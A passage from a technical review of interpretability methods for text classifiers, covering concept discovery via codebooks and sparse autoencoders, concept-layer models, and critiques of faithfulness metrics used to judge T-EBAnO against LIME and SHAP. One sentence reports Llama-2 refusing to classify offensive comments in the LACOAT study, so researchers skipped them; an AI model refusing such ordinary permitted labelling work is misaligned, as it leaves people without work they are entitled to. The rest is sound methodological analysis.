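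### Learning a codebook across layers

Newer methods replace clustering with vector quantisation. A neural network learns a codebook, a fixed list of vectors, and represents each inner-layer vector by an entry close to it. The words that share an entry form a latent concept.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, present CLVQ-VAE, which uses two layers at once. For BERT and RoBERTa, it works as follows:

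1. An encoder adjusts the layer-8 vector of each word. At least half of the result is always the original vector, so the encoder can't replace it completely.
2. The network picks one of 400 codebook entries. During training it chooses at random among the five nearest, with closer ones more likely, so that more entries get used.
3. A decoder tries to reconstruct the word's layer-12 vector from the selected entries.
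4. Training reduces the reconstruction error and keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook.

The aim is to find concepts that persist between layers and help to predict what the model computes next. However, the encoder's output also reaches the decoder without going through the codebook. Garg and colleagues argue that this path can carry low-level detail, leaving the codebook to represent broader concepts. Because of this path, a successful reconstruction doesn't show that the codebook contains everything relevant.

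Many of the resulting concepts reflect the label of the whole text. In film reviews, RoBERTa's vector for "entertainment" was assigned to one concept in a negative review and another in a positive one. Negative reviews supplied 91% of the words assigned to the first concept, and positive reviews supplied 97% of those assigned to the second. The word means the same thing in both reviews, so the two concepts are better at distinguishing the reviews than at distinguishing uses of the word.

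The study with human judges is better designed than LACOAT's. Fourteen annotators had to guess the model's prediction from only a word cloud for each concept, without seeing the review. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with LACOAT's clustering. The sample included wrong predictions, so the annotators couldn't succeed just by recognising the review's true sentiment. But the sample contained only 19 reviews, and the annotators usually agreed with each other, so the difference amounts to about five reviews.

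The advantage was smaller when language models were the judges. On a scale where 1 is poor, 2 is fair and 3 is good, they rated CLVQ-VAE's concepts 1.89 on average and the clustered ones 1.68.

### Removing a concept's direction

Garg and colleagues removed concepts by projection, as earlier researchers had done with the refusal direction. They found the entry for a text's most influential word and removed its direction from the text's layer-8 vector. A small separate classifier, trained on the original vectors, then predicted the label from the changed vector. This measures what the vector still contains, but the model itself never processes it.

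Their controls are more informative than LACOAT's, because they also removed other entries from the codebook. The table shows the separate classifier's accuracy on film reviews:

| Direction removed | RoBERTa | BERT | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 82% | 87% |
| A random direction | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| Another concept in the codebook | 62% | 78% | 71% |
| The text's own concept | 6% | 53% | 61% |

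Removing the text's own concept had the largest effect in all three models. But in Qwen2.5, removing a different concept caused a drop more than 60% as large, so much of the effect wasn't specific to the text. On news articles, removing a different concept caused a larger drop in Qwen2.5 than removing the text's own. The researchers favored concepts far from the text's own for this comparison, which probably made it easier for the text's own concept to show the larger effect.

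RoBERTa's 6% accuracy is suspiciously low, because a classifier with no information about two equally common labels should be right half the time. If it is wrong 94% of the time, its input must still contain information about the label, which it associates with the wrong class. This can happen because negative and positive reviews usually lose different concepts, so the removal itself can indicate the label. The result shows that removing the concept has a strong effect, but not that it cleanly erases information.

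Random directions are also a weak control. If *h* is the text's vector and *v* the concept's, projection removes this share of the squared length of *h*:

share removed = cos(*h*, *v*)²

Removing a random direction from a 768-dimensional vector takes away an average of 0.13% of its squared length, while removing a concept direction whose cosine with the vector is 0.95 takes away 90%. Vectors in many models lie in a narrow cone, so removing even an unrelated concept may take away a large share. A fair control would therefore take away about as much of the vector as removing the concept does.

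### VQLC and the cost of clustering

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the approach. Its method, VQLC, uses only one layer, normally the last. It learns a codebook of 400 entries from which a decoder can reconstruct that layer's vectors, then averages the encoded vectors assigned to each entry to get the concept's vector.

The main benefit is reduced computing time and memory use. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 vectors from Qwen2.5, each containing 2,048 numbers. It needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors and failed on larger sets. Pairwise distances account for most of that memory, because 200,000 vectors form about 20 billion pairs, and storing one distance for each takes 160 GB at eight bytes per number.

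VQLC processed 500,000 vectors in about nine minutes using 2.5 GB of memory. Ordinary k-means took about seven minutes but needed 17.5 GB. VQLC saves memory by processing the vectors in small batches. A standard variant of k-means also does this and would probably narrow the gap in memory use.

VQLC's removal test uses the model's own output. Yu and colleagues projected the concept's direction out of the last-layer vector at the classification token, or at the final token in decoder-only models, and measured how much the model's confidence and label changed. The results for VQLC were:

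| Texts | RoBERTa | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.73, 88% of labels | 0.03, 35% | 0.20, 20% |
| Film reviews | 0.49, 46% | 0.06, 37% | 0.09, 8% |
| Comments tested for toxicity | 0.47, 44% | 0.12, 14% | 0.17, 16% |

The confidence changes for RoBERTa were nearly the same when clusters from k-means or LACOAT replaced VQLC's. On news articles, for example, they were 0.72 for both. For Llama-2, all three methods had small effects, from 0.01 to 0.12, though VQLC's were the largest.

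RoBERTa's results are close to what we would expect if the removal destroyed all information about the label. A model that starts out certain and then gives every text the same output loses an average of 0.5 in confidence with two equally common labels, and 0.75 with four. RoBERTa's confidence fell by 0.47 and 0.49 on the two-label tasks, and by 0.73 on the news articles, which have four topics. If any concept with the right label can have this effect, the test can't show which method found the better concepts.

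### Why Llama-2 responded less

The most obvious difference is that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on each task but only prompted Llama-2. Fine-tuning trains RoBERTa's vector mainly to separate the labels. Llama-2's final vector has to support predicting any next word, and the part that distinguishes "positive" from "negative" may be small. LACOAT's concepts show a similar pattern, with 95% of RoBERTa's last-layer concepts for film reviews dominated by one label, compared with 67% of Llama-2's.

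The two models also differ in architecture, size and number of dimensions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on the reviews and repeating the test would check this effect more directly.

The measure of confidence may also exaggerate the gap. On news articles, removing the concept changed 35% of Llama-2's labels but moved its confidence by only 0.03. This could happen if the four topics had nearly equal probabilities before the removal, or if confidence was measured over the whole vocabulary and most of the probability went to other words. Rescaling the probabilities over the permitted answers would help to distinguish between these explanations. On film reviews, removing the concept changed 46% of RoBERTa's labels and 37% of Llama-2's, a much smaller gap than the one in confidence.

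A prompted model can also refuse the task. In the LACOAT study, Llama-2 would not classify many of the comments because of their offensive content, so the researchers had to skip them.

Yu and colleagues report no results for random directions in the VQLC test. Llama-2's response was small, and it is unclear how much of it was specific to the concepts without those results or, preferably, a control that removes as much of the vector as removing the concepts does.

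### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering and vector quantisation assign each vector to a single concept. This suits a review that only criticises the acting, but not one that criticises the acting and praises the music. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead represents a vector as a sum of several features:

*z* = *σ*(*Wh* + *b*)

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + a constant

Each *d* is the learned direction for one feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature in the text. There are usually many more features than dimensions, but training keeps most of the *z* values at zero. In a TopK SAE, the function *σ* keeps only the *k* largest values, the same limit that Trifonov and colleagues used for their sentence embeddings.

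General-purpose SAEs learn from a wide range of text, so most of their features are irrelevant to a given classifier. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, designed ClassifSAE to concentrate the relevant ones. It trains on a single vector per text, taken from the classifier's own dataset, and makes two changes to a TopK SAE:

- A small classifier has to reproduce the language model's label from a chosen subset of the features. The features that matter for the task therefore collect in this subset, while the others help with the reconstruction.
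- A penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than 10% of the texts in a batch. Without it, some features were active almost everywhere and largely duplicated one another.

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with four other methods on seven language models and four datasets, using 20 concepts for each method. The other methods included independent component analysis (ICA), a much simpler method from 1994, and HI-Concept, which trains its concepts to affect the prediction. The table gives averages over the datasets for three of the models. Each entry shows how often removing one concept changed the label in texts where it was active, followed by the share of texts in which the average concept was active.

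| Method | BERT | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 2%, 100% | 3%, 100% | 4%, 100% |
| TopK SAE | 2%, 20% | 9%, 35% | 16%, 42% |
| HI-Concept | 30%, 39% | 26%, 59% | 7%, 61% |
| ClassifSAE | 10%, 10% | 12%, 10% | 18%, 10% |

An ordinary SAE's concepts had clearly stronger effects than ICA's only in the three largest models. In BERT and the other smaller models, their effects were about as weak as ICA's. HI-Concept's concepts had the strongest effects in most models, as its training would suggest. ClassifSAE trained much faster than HI-Concept, taking 14 minutes instead of 84 for Llama 3.1, because it doesn't run the language model's remaining layers during training.

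The classifier's label also stayed the same in 96 to 98% of texts when Le Bail and colleagues replaced the original vector with its reconstruction from ClassifSAE's 20 concepts alone. Removing any one concept usually left the label unchanged, so the remaining concepts must often have been enough to support it.

Le Bail and colleagues measured a concept's coherence as the average similarity between the texts that activate it, using embeddings from a separate model. ClassifSAE had the highest score on six of the seven models. Part of this advantage probably comes from the 10% limit. In a balanced set of news articles on four topics, a concept active in 10% of the texts can stay within one topic, while one active in 61% has to cover at least three. A fairer comparison would use concepts that are active equally often.

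These results are also relevant to the gap between RoBERTa and Llama-2. Removing ClassifSAE's concepts changed the label about as often in fine-tuned decoders (12 to 15% of the time) as in fine-tuned encoders (10 to 14%). Although the removal test was different, the similar rates suggest that the decoder architecture alone doesn't make predictions insensitive to concepts.

### SAEs against simpler methods

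Garg and colleagues cite 2025 research that found that SAEs did not consistently outperform simpler baselines on practical tasks, and that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned different features. The second finding is a problem for explanations because two users could get different concepts for the same model.

Their own tests were also unfavourable to SAEs. In all six pairings of a model (Llama-2 or Qwen2.5) with a dataset, removing a concept found by hierarchical clustering lowered accuracy more than removing the ten strongest SAE features. On film reviews, removing the cluster's direction reduced Llama-2's accuracy from 91% to 78%, while removing the SAE features hardly changed it. Garg and colleagues think this is because SAEs tend to split one concept across many features.

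Another possible cause is the component that all the vectors share. A cluster's average includes this component, so removing the average's direction from a vector can take away a large part of it. The SAE first subtracts the dataset's average, so its features need not include the shared component. If this explains the difference, the cluster had a larger effect because the test removed more of the vector, not because the cluster was a better concept.

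The VQLC study shows that the effect of removing a feature can depend heavily on how it is removed. The study compared VQLC with a ready-made SAE for a newer Qwen model. To get one direction per SAE feature, the researchers averaged the vectors of all the tokens for which that feature was strongest. On comments tested for toxicity, removing this direction changed the model's confidence by 0.09, compared with 0.30 for VQLC. But when they set the five strongest SAE features to zero and reconstructed the vector, the confidence changed by 0.33. On film reviews, VQLC changed the confidence much more than the SAE did with either removal method.

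### Building concepts into the model

All the methods so far look for concepts in a trained model, which may not use those concepts to make its predictions. A concept layer avoids this problem by making the predictions depend on the concepts from the start.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attach small networks to several layers of a language model. Each network converts a token's vector into a short list of concept values and multiplies each value by a gate between 0 and 1, which can switch the concept off for that token. It then takes a weighted average over the tokens. The final classifier receives only these averages, and computes the score of each label as

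score = Σ *a* × *w* × *c* + a constant, summed over all layers and concepts

Here *c* is the value of a concept at one layer, *w* is its learned weight for the label, and *a* is the label's attention to that layer. Each product *a* × *w* × *c* is the concept's exact contribution to the score, as long as the attention stays fixed. The language model's layers pass their full vectors to one another, so the concepts explain only the last step, from those vectors to the label.

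Ranjbar and colleagues had no list of concepts to train on. Extra terms in the training objective encourage the network to use few concepts at a time and to avoid duplicates. After training, two language models generate candidate names for each concept from the phrases that activate it most, and a third selects one. The researchers treat the names as descriptions for inspection, because a name can sound convincing even when the evidence for it is weak.

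To test whether the classifier relies on its concepts, they set the concepts with the largest contributions to zero, recomputed the prediction, and compared the change with that from removing the same number of concepts at random. They report that the targeted removals had strong effects compared with the random ones in a task where Qwen fills in a missing verb.

In the classification tasks, the method almost guarantees such a difference. Suppose four concepts contribute 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4 to a score. Removing the largest lowers the score by 2.0, while removing one at random lowers it by an average of 0.55. The same would happen with four meaningless numbers that contributed unequally. The researchers acknowledge that the test shows that the model relies on the selected dimensions, not that each dimension is a clean concept. It would be more informative to compare the gap with the one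 for an ordinary classifier's hidden units.

The concept layer also costs some accuracy. On GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 emotion labels, Ranjbar and colleagues compared several versions by macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the labels so that rare emotions count as much as common ones:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.523 |
| Concepts added to the fine-tuned model, whose layers then stay fixed | 0.509 |
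| Concepts and model trained together, several layers | 0.459 |
| Concepts and model trained together, last layer only | 0.459 |
| Concepts added to RoBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.380 |

Using several layers didn't improve accuracy over using only the last one, but it shows where in the model each concept comes from. Fine-tuning first and adding the concepts afterwards lost only 0.014, so this is the more attractive option for someone who already has a trained classifier. However, it replaces that classifier's final step, so the concepts explain the new version's predictions, which may differ from the original's on the texts a user wants to understand.

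## Testing whether the explanations are faithful

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers usually remove the words it highlights and measure how much the prediction changes. This test is less informative for T-EBAnO than for most methods, because T-EBAnO uses the same measurement to select which words to highlight.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most widely used measures are comprehensiveness, which is how much the label's probability falls when the explanation's words are removed, and sufficiency, which is how much it falls when only those words are kept. Both are part of *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of texts in which people marked the words that justify each label.

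Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example "I like this movie. The acting is great." A classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the whole review and 0.4 when the explanation's words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the explanation's words alone give 0.65, sufficiency is 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

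Many methods rank all the words in a text instead of picking out a group. Researchers then remove the top word, the top two, the top three and so on, and average the results:

comprehensiveness of a ranking = (1/*N*) × Σ [p(label | text) − p(label | text without the top *i* words)], summed over *i* = 1, …, *N*

The score depends on the model as well as the explanation. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with toy models that take four words and output 1 when all four are present. In one model, the words add 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the output. Removing them one at a time in that order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. In another model, the words add 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the same procedure gives 0.90. Both rankings are correct, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer words.

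Trying every possible order gives the range of scores that any explanation could get:

| Toy model | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Adds 0.7 if either of two words is present, and 0.3 if either of the other two is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Adds 0.7 only if both of two words are present, and 0.3 only if both of the other two are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

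The third model has redundant pairs of words, like "awful" and "bad" in the hypothetical sentiment classifier. Removing the first word of a pair changes nothing, so even a perfect ranking scores only 0.60.

Real classifiers differ just as much. Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal on short Yelp reviews. The highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. They therefore rescale each score:

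normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

If the lowest possible score were zero for both models, a raw score of 0.25 would become 0.83 for the RoBERTa model and 0.31 for the BERT model.

Texts longer than about a dozen words have too many possible orders to try them all, so the researchers estimate the limits with a beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. Keeping five candidates was enough for most datasets, but the AG News articles needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that news classifiers often depend on combinations of words that must be deleted together before the prediction changes. If so, a method that deletes groups of words should suit news articles.

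Normalising the scores often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed which explanation method did best on a given model. Raw scores are therefore usually good enough to compare T-EBAnO with other methods on the same classifier, but they are a poor basis for saying that it works better on news than on film reviews.

### The comparison with LIME and SHAP

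Ventura and colleagues compared T-EBAnO's clusters with the words that LIME and SHAP scored highest. They trained two new BERT classifiers for this, one for film reviews and one for AG News. T-EBAnO highlighted an average of about 20% of the tokens in the reviews and 30% in the news articles, so the researchers removed the top 20% or 30% according to LIME and SHAP. The table shows the average fall in the label's probability and the average time per explanation:

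| Texts | T-EBAnO | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 71%, 38 seconds | 48%, 304 seconds | 59%, 484 seconds |
| News articles | 75%, 4 seconds | 60%, 239 seconds | 61%, 16 seconds |

Ventura and colleagues conclude that T-EBAnO's explanations are more faithful and much faster to produce. The difference in speed is real, but it ranges from a factor of 4 to 60 and depends on the settings, since the researchers had LIME test 5,000 altered versions of each text.

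The difference in faithfulness is harder to interpret. The comparison measures comprehensiveness but not sufficiency, so it doesn't show whether the highlighted words could support the prediction alone. The sizes of the highlighted groups also match only on average. Suppose that flipping the label takes 5% of the words in one review and 35% in another. T-EBAnO can use 5% in the first and 35% in the second, an average of 20%, and flip both labels. A method that has to use 20% every time flips only the first, even if it ranks the words perfectly.

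### Choosing and judging by the same measure

The bigger problem is that the test is circular. T-EBAnO deletes hundreds of groups of words, selects one largely because deleting it lowers the label's probability, and is then scored on how much that deletion lowers it. Neither LIME nor SHAP measures the effect of deleting its top 20% of words together.

A search over many groups can also succeed by luck. Suppose that none of the 559 clusters and pairs in a 200-word text matters, but that each deletion has a 1% chance of flipping the label by accident, perhaps by breaking a sentence in an unfortunate place. If the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one group flips the label is

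1 − 0.99⁵⁵⁹ = 99.6%

T-EBAnO would then present an accident as the explanation, and repeating the same deletion would confirm it every time.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, take the argument further. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency really measure the quality of an explanation, they ask, why not search directly for the explanation with the best score? They did this with a beam search on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, using film-review sentences that averaged 19 words:

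| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leaving out one word | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Simple gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 |

With 100 candidates at each step, beam search beat the other methods and took slightly less time than LIME. With a single candidate, it still beat LIME and took less than a tenth of the time. T-EBAnO's advantage over LIME and SHAP may likewise arise because a method that searches for large falls in probability finds larger ones than methods that don't.

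Leave-one-out scores each word by the effect of removing that word alone. It therefore gets a perfect 1.000 on a measure that compares each word's score with that effect, while LIME gets 0.527. Zhou and Shah point out that anyone can construct a measure on which a given method wins.

Explanations can be right even if the test of them is circular. Zhou and Shah checked whether the explanations they found by search did well only on the measures they had optimised. When words were removed in beam search's order, the label flipped after 25% of them were gone on average, compared with 28% in LIME's order. The searched explanations also still did better when the researchers randomly disturbed the rankings. So choosing words by the effect of removing them can produce reasonable explanations, but the evidence for this has to come from a test that wasn't used to choose the words.

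T-EBAnO's strongest claim may be about efficiency. A simple search that at each step removes the word whose loss most damages the prediction would need 7,220 runs of the classifier to choose 40 words from a 200-word text. T-EBAnO tests its clusters and pairs in 559 runs. If close vectors lead the search to groups that matter, they save a lot of computation. But the comparison with LIME and SHAP can't show whether the vectors help or whether any 559 groups would have worked as well.

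### High scores without better explanations

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hsia and colleagues demonstrated it by raising the scores of a BERT film-review classifier while leaving its predictions and explanations for complete reviews essentially unchanged.

They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the explanation's words, or lacked them. The detector passed complete reviews to the original classifier. When the explanation's words were missing, the system set the label's probability to 0, and when only those words were present, it set the probability to 1. This raised the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. Even for explanations made of random words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME had reached with the original classifier.

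The altered system is a different model, and its output does depend on whether those words are present, but only in incomplete texts. Its behaviour on ordinary reviews is unchanged, so the higher score gives no information about how it processes them.

Nobody rigged T-EBAnO's classifiers in this way, but its search may still find accidental quirks in how they handle incomplete text. Hase and colleagues found that damaging deletions became harder to find after a classifier was trained on incomplete texts, which suggests that such quirks are common.

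The original classifier's results in Hsia and colleagues' experiment also show how redundant film reviews are. After they removed the 10% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, the classifier still gave its original label an average probability of 78%. With only those tokens, the average was 86%. Small sets of words were often enough to support the prediction but seldom necessary for it, so a low comprehensiveness score may reflect redundancy in the review rather than a bad explanation.

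### The comparison with random groups

Ventura and colleagues also compared their clusters with random groups of words. This is a better test of the embeddings because both kinds of group went through the same selection rule, so any bias the rule may have toward lucky deletions applies to both.

For each of 512 film reviews and 512 news articles, the researchers drew five random groups of one token, five of two tokens, and so on, up to groups covering 80% of the text. This gave about 460 random groups per review and 185 per article. They tested at least five times as many random groups as clusters, and testing the random groups took about six times as long for reviews and 4.5 times as long for news.

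The researchers then looked at the selected groups with an nPIR of at least 0.9. For a label with an initial probability of 0.99, that means a fall to about 0.10 or lower. Three quarters of these groups contained less than 35% of the tokens in the reviews and less than 50% in the news articles. For random groups, the limits were 55% and 70%.

This is the best evidence that clustering helps. The random search tested many small groups, and the selection rule favours small groups. If small random groups were as influential as clusters, the search would often have chosen one.

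However, the range of sizes may explain part of the gap. In a 115-token review, the average random group covers 40% of the text, while the review's 54 clusters cover 17% each on average. Many more random groups than clusters therefore delete most of the text, which can change a prediction that smaller deletions don't. Each time this happens, the typical size of an influential random group goes up.

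Ventura and colleagues report the sizes of the influential groups but not how many texts each method succeeded on, so the clusters may look more precise only because they failed on texts where large random groups succeeded. Suppose that in six reviews out of ten, both methods find an influential group covering 20% of the text. In the other four, no cluster is influential, but a random group covering 70% is. The 75th percentile of size would then be 20% for clusters and 70% for random groups, even though the two were the same size in every review where both methods succeeded.

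They also report that the average random group had an nPIR of only 0.10 in reviews and 0.07 in news, and take this as a sign that the tokens need careful selection. A fair comparison would use the average cluster, because the best of several dozen clusters would score well above an average random group even if the clusters were random themselves.

### Asking people

Ventura and colleagues also tested their explanations on people. They took 12 news articles and 8 online comments, all correctly classified, and picked one highly influential group of words and one neutral group from each. The 108 participants saw the text, the predicted label with its probability, and the highlighted words. They rated each group as very relevant, relevant or not relevant, which produced 4,320 judgements.

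People generally rated the influential groups as more relevant than the neutral ones, and they agreed fairly well with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 after the researchers merged the two positive answers. On a five-point scale, 79% of participants gave the explanations one of the top two ratings for ease of understanding.

The survey measures plausibility. Participants could judge whether the words were good reasons for the label, but they couldn't tell whether the classifier had used them. If the classifier had reached the same label through a misleading cue, participants would have seen the same text and probably given the same answers. Most of them were experts in machine learning, but they still couldn't know from their expertise how a particular classifier had reached its label.

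Using only correct predictions makes agreement between participants and T-EBAnO more likely. When a classifier correctly labels an article as sport, both will probably pick out sporting words as the reason. They are more likely to disagree when the prediction is wrong or the classifier relies on an accident of its training data. For example, T-EBAnO found that a ULMFiT classifier (an LSTM network) relied on the name of the news agency Reuters to label an article "business". A participant might well call "Reuters" irrelevant even though the explanation is correct about the classifier.

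*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives a similar example. In a collection of online discussions, 11 of the 13 occurrences of the surname "Kolstad" are in posts about electronics, so a topic classifier can reasonably learn to associate the name with that topic. One explanation method marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found more generally that the words people choose as reasons don't necessarily have good comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores.

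The survey also left out film reviews because the researchers wanted short texts. T-EBAnO's explanations are harder to read in long texts. The "apparently random pool of words" from the Barbara Stanwyck complaint was one of 15 clusters and had an nPIR of 0.899. In the same discussion, Ventura and colleagues describe such explanations as "more understandable and meaningful" for the user than a list of all the adjectives and verbs. The cluster is shorter than that list, but a reader may still not see why its words belong together. The score doesn't show whether they do, because a random group of the same size might have scored just as high, and nobody has reported that comparison for this review.

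A more demanding survey would ask people to predict what the classifier will do after a change to the text, such as removing one sentence. Their success would depend on whether the explanation told them something true about the classifier. Mixing in groups from LIME and from random selection, without saying which method produced each one, would also help.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can train a classifier so that it must use a particular cue, then check whether the explanation identifies that cue. Because the correct answer is known, this test does not rely on people's opinions or on the effects of deletion.

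Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used this approach because classifiers often learn such shortcuts by themselves. Earlier researchers had found that BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues invented special tokens and inserted them into copies of real texts, with one of three rules for the label:

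- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second special token is also present.
- The order of two tokens determines the label.

The copies added 20% to the training data. For the two-token rules, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into some of the ordinary texts, so that neither token was enough to predict the label by itself.

They checked in two ways that the classifiers used the planted tokens. Classifiers trained with the copies scored at least 99.7% on new texts whose labels followed the rule. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the other words gave no useful information about the planted labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

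The researchers then counted how many of the planted tokens an explanation ranked at the top. If there were two planted tokens and an explanation put one of them in its top two, it scored 0.5. The table shows the average scores on film reviews for good settings of each method:

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
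|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Methods that did well on rules with one token did not always do well on rules with two. With the LSTM, gradient times input found the token every time when the rule had only one, but it found only 35% of the tokens in the contextual rule. The best method also depended on the classifier. The length of the gradient worked best for BERT, but with the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in each two-token rule. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

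Zhou and Shah call tests with planted cues unsolvable in a useful sense, because only the researcher knows where the cues are, so an explanation method can't search for a high score. It can search for a high comprehensiveness score, since it has everything needed to calculate one.

Their planted cues show that the two kinds of test can disagree. In one experiment, they gave the reviews random labels and spread the cue over many small words. "A", "an" and "the" all became "a" for one label and "the" for the other, and similar rules applied to prepositions, pronouns and punctuation. On average this changed 27% of the words. Beam search, which scored highest on comprehensiveness, found 60% of the relevant words, slightly behind LIME (63%) and SHAP (65%). A random ranking found 27%. When the cue was made of whole inserted sentences, the simple gradient did nearly as well as LIME (70% against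 72%), even though it had the lowest comprehensiveness of any method except random order.

The cue made of small words would be a particularly relevant test for T-EBAnO because its scattered words all support the same label. If fine-tuning brings their vectors together, clustering should group them. If the vectors of "the", "on" and "you" stay apart because the words have different grammatical roles, T-EBAnO would split the cue among several clusters and might find that none of them has much influence.

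### Hybrid documents

Planting a cue requires training a new classifier, but Poerner and colleagues found a way to test explanations of an existing one. They took texts with known labels, shuffled their sentences, and joined ten sentences at a time into a hybrid document. If the classifier labels the hybrid document "electronics", the word that the explanation ranks highest should come from a text about electronics.

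The test used five kinds of network, on Yelp reviews and on posts from 20 discussion groups. Picking a word at random was right 66 to 70% of the time on the reviews, which had only two labels, and 19 to 22% on the posts. The best method overall was a version of LIME that samples short runs of words instead of scattered ones. It was right 91 to 94% of the time on the reviews and 83 to 89% on the posts.

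They compared deleting a word alone with deleting each run of seven words that contained it and averaging the effects. Deleting the runs worked better for all five networks on both sets of texts. The largest improvement was for the LSTM on the discussion posts, from 54% to 77%.

Part of this advantage may come from the test itself, because the right answer is a whole sentence, and averaging over long runs tends to put the highest score in the middle of a relevant passage. Poerner and colleagues also ran a test in which the right answer was a single word, the subject that determines whether a verb is singular or plural. In that test, deleting one word at a time did at least as well as deleting seven. The best number of words to delete at once evidently depends on the size of the cue, which supports T-EBAnO's practice of trying groups of different sizes.

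The labels in hybrid documents are only approximate, because a positive review can contain a negative sentence and most reviews contain neutral ones. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the scores for comparing methods but not as absolute measures of accuracy.

None of these tests with known answers covers groups of words formed from embeddings. Bastings, Poerner, Zhou and their colleagues all tested scores for individual words, and Bastings and colleagues explicitly left out methods designed to capture interactions. The 2025 and 2026 studies of latent concepts removed directions found across a whole corpus rather than checking a group of words within one text. These results therefore don't show whether T-EBAnO's clusters would recover a planted cue.

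### A protocol for word groups

A convincing test of T-EBAnO would combine the controls that these studies used separately. Researchers should fix all the settings in advance and include texts that the classifier gets wrong. They could then proceed as follows:

1. Compare the clusters with random groups of exactly the same sizes. The easiest way is to keep the clusters but shuffle the words among them, then select the best group by the usual rule. This gives the random version the same number of attempts as well as the same sizes. After 99 shuffles, a real group that beats 97 of them is in the top 3% of the 100 results. If closeness doesn't matter, the real group will reach the top 5% in only about 5% of texts. A stricter version exchanges adjectives only with adjectives, nouns only with nouns, and so on. If the clusters lose their advantage, they were probably just separating parts of speech.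 A 100-word text gives 54 clusters, so the whole comparison takes 5,400 runs. By their own formula, Edin and colleagues' search used about 50,000 runs for a text of that length, and it took around a minute on one graphics card.

2. Give competing methods the same search budget, and remove the same number of words from each text. If T-EBAnO selects 9 words in one review and 40 in another, LIME's explanations should also contain 9 and 40. The competitors should include a direct search for damaging deletions, since beating LIME shows little about a method that searches for large effects. They should also include clusters made from static embeddings such as GloVe. If these do equally well, the classifier's own vectors add nothing.

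3. Select the groups with one kind of perturbation and judge them with another. For example, T-EBAnO could choose groups by deletion, and the researchers could then mask the same words or fill the gaps with other text. A group that changed the prediction only because its deletion broke a sentence should lose much of its effect. The two perturbations will still share some faults, so this reduces the circularity without removing it. The researchers should also run the classifier on the selected words alone, to measure sufficiency.

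4. Repeat everything with different random seeds. Rerunning k-means shows whether the same words keep ending up together. Training several copies of the classifier shows whether the advantage over shuffled groups depends on one lucky run. The groups themselves may differ between copies, because the copies may rely on different words. The researchers should also make small changes to the texts that leave their meaning intact. Luo and colleagues call a method stable if similar inputs get similar explanations, unless the difference between them matters for the task.

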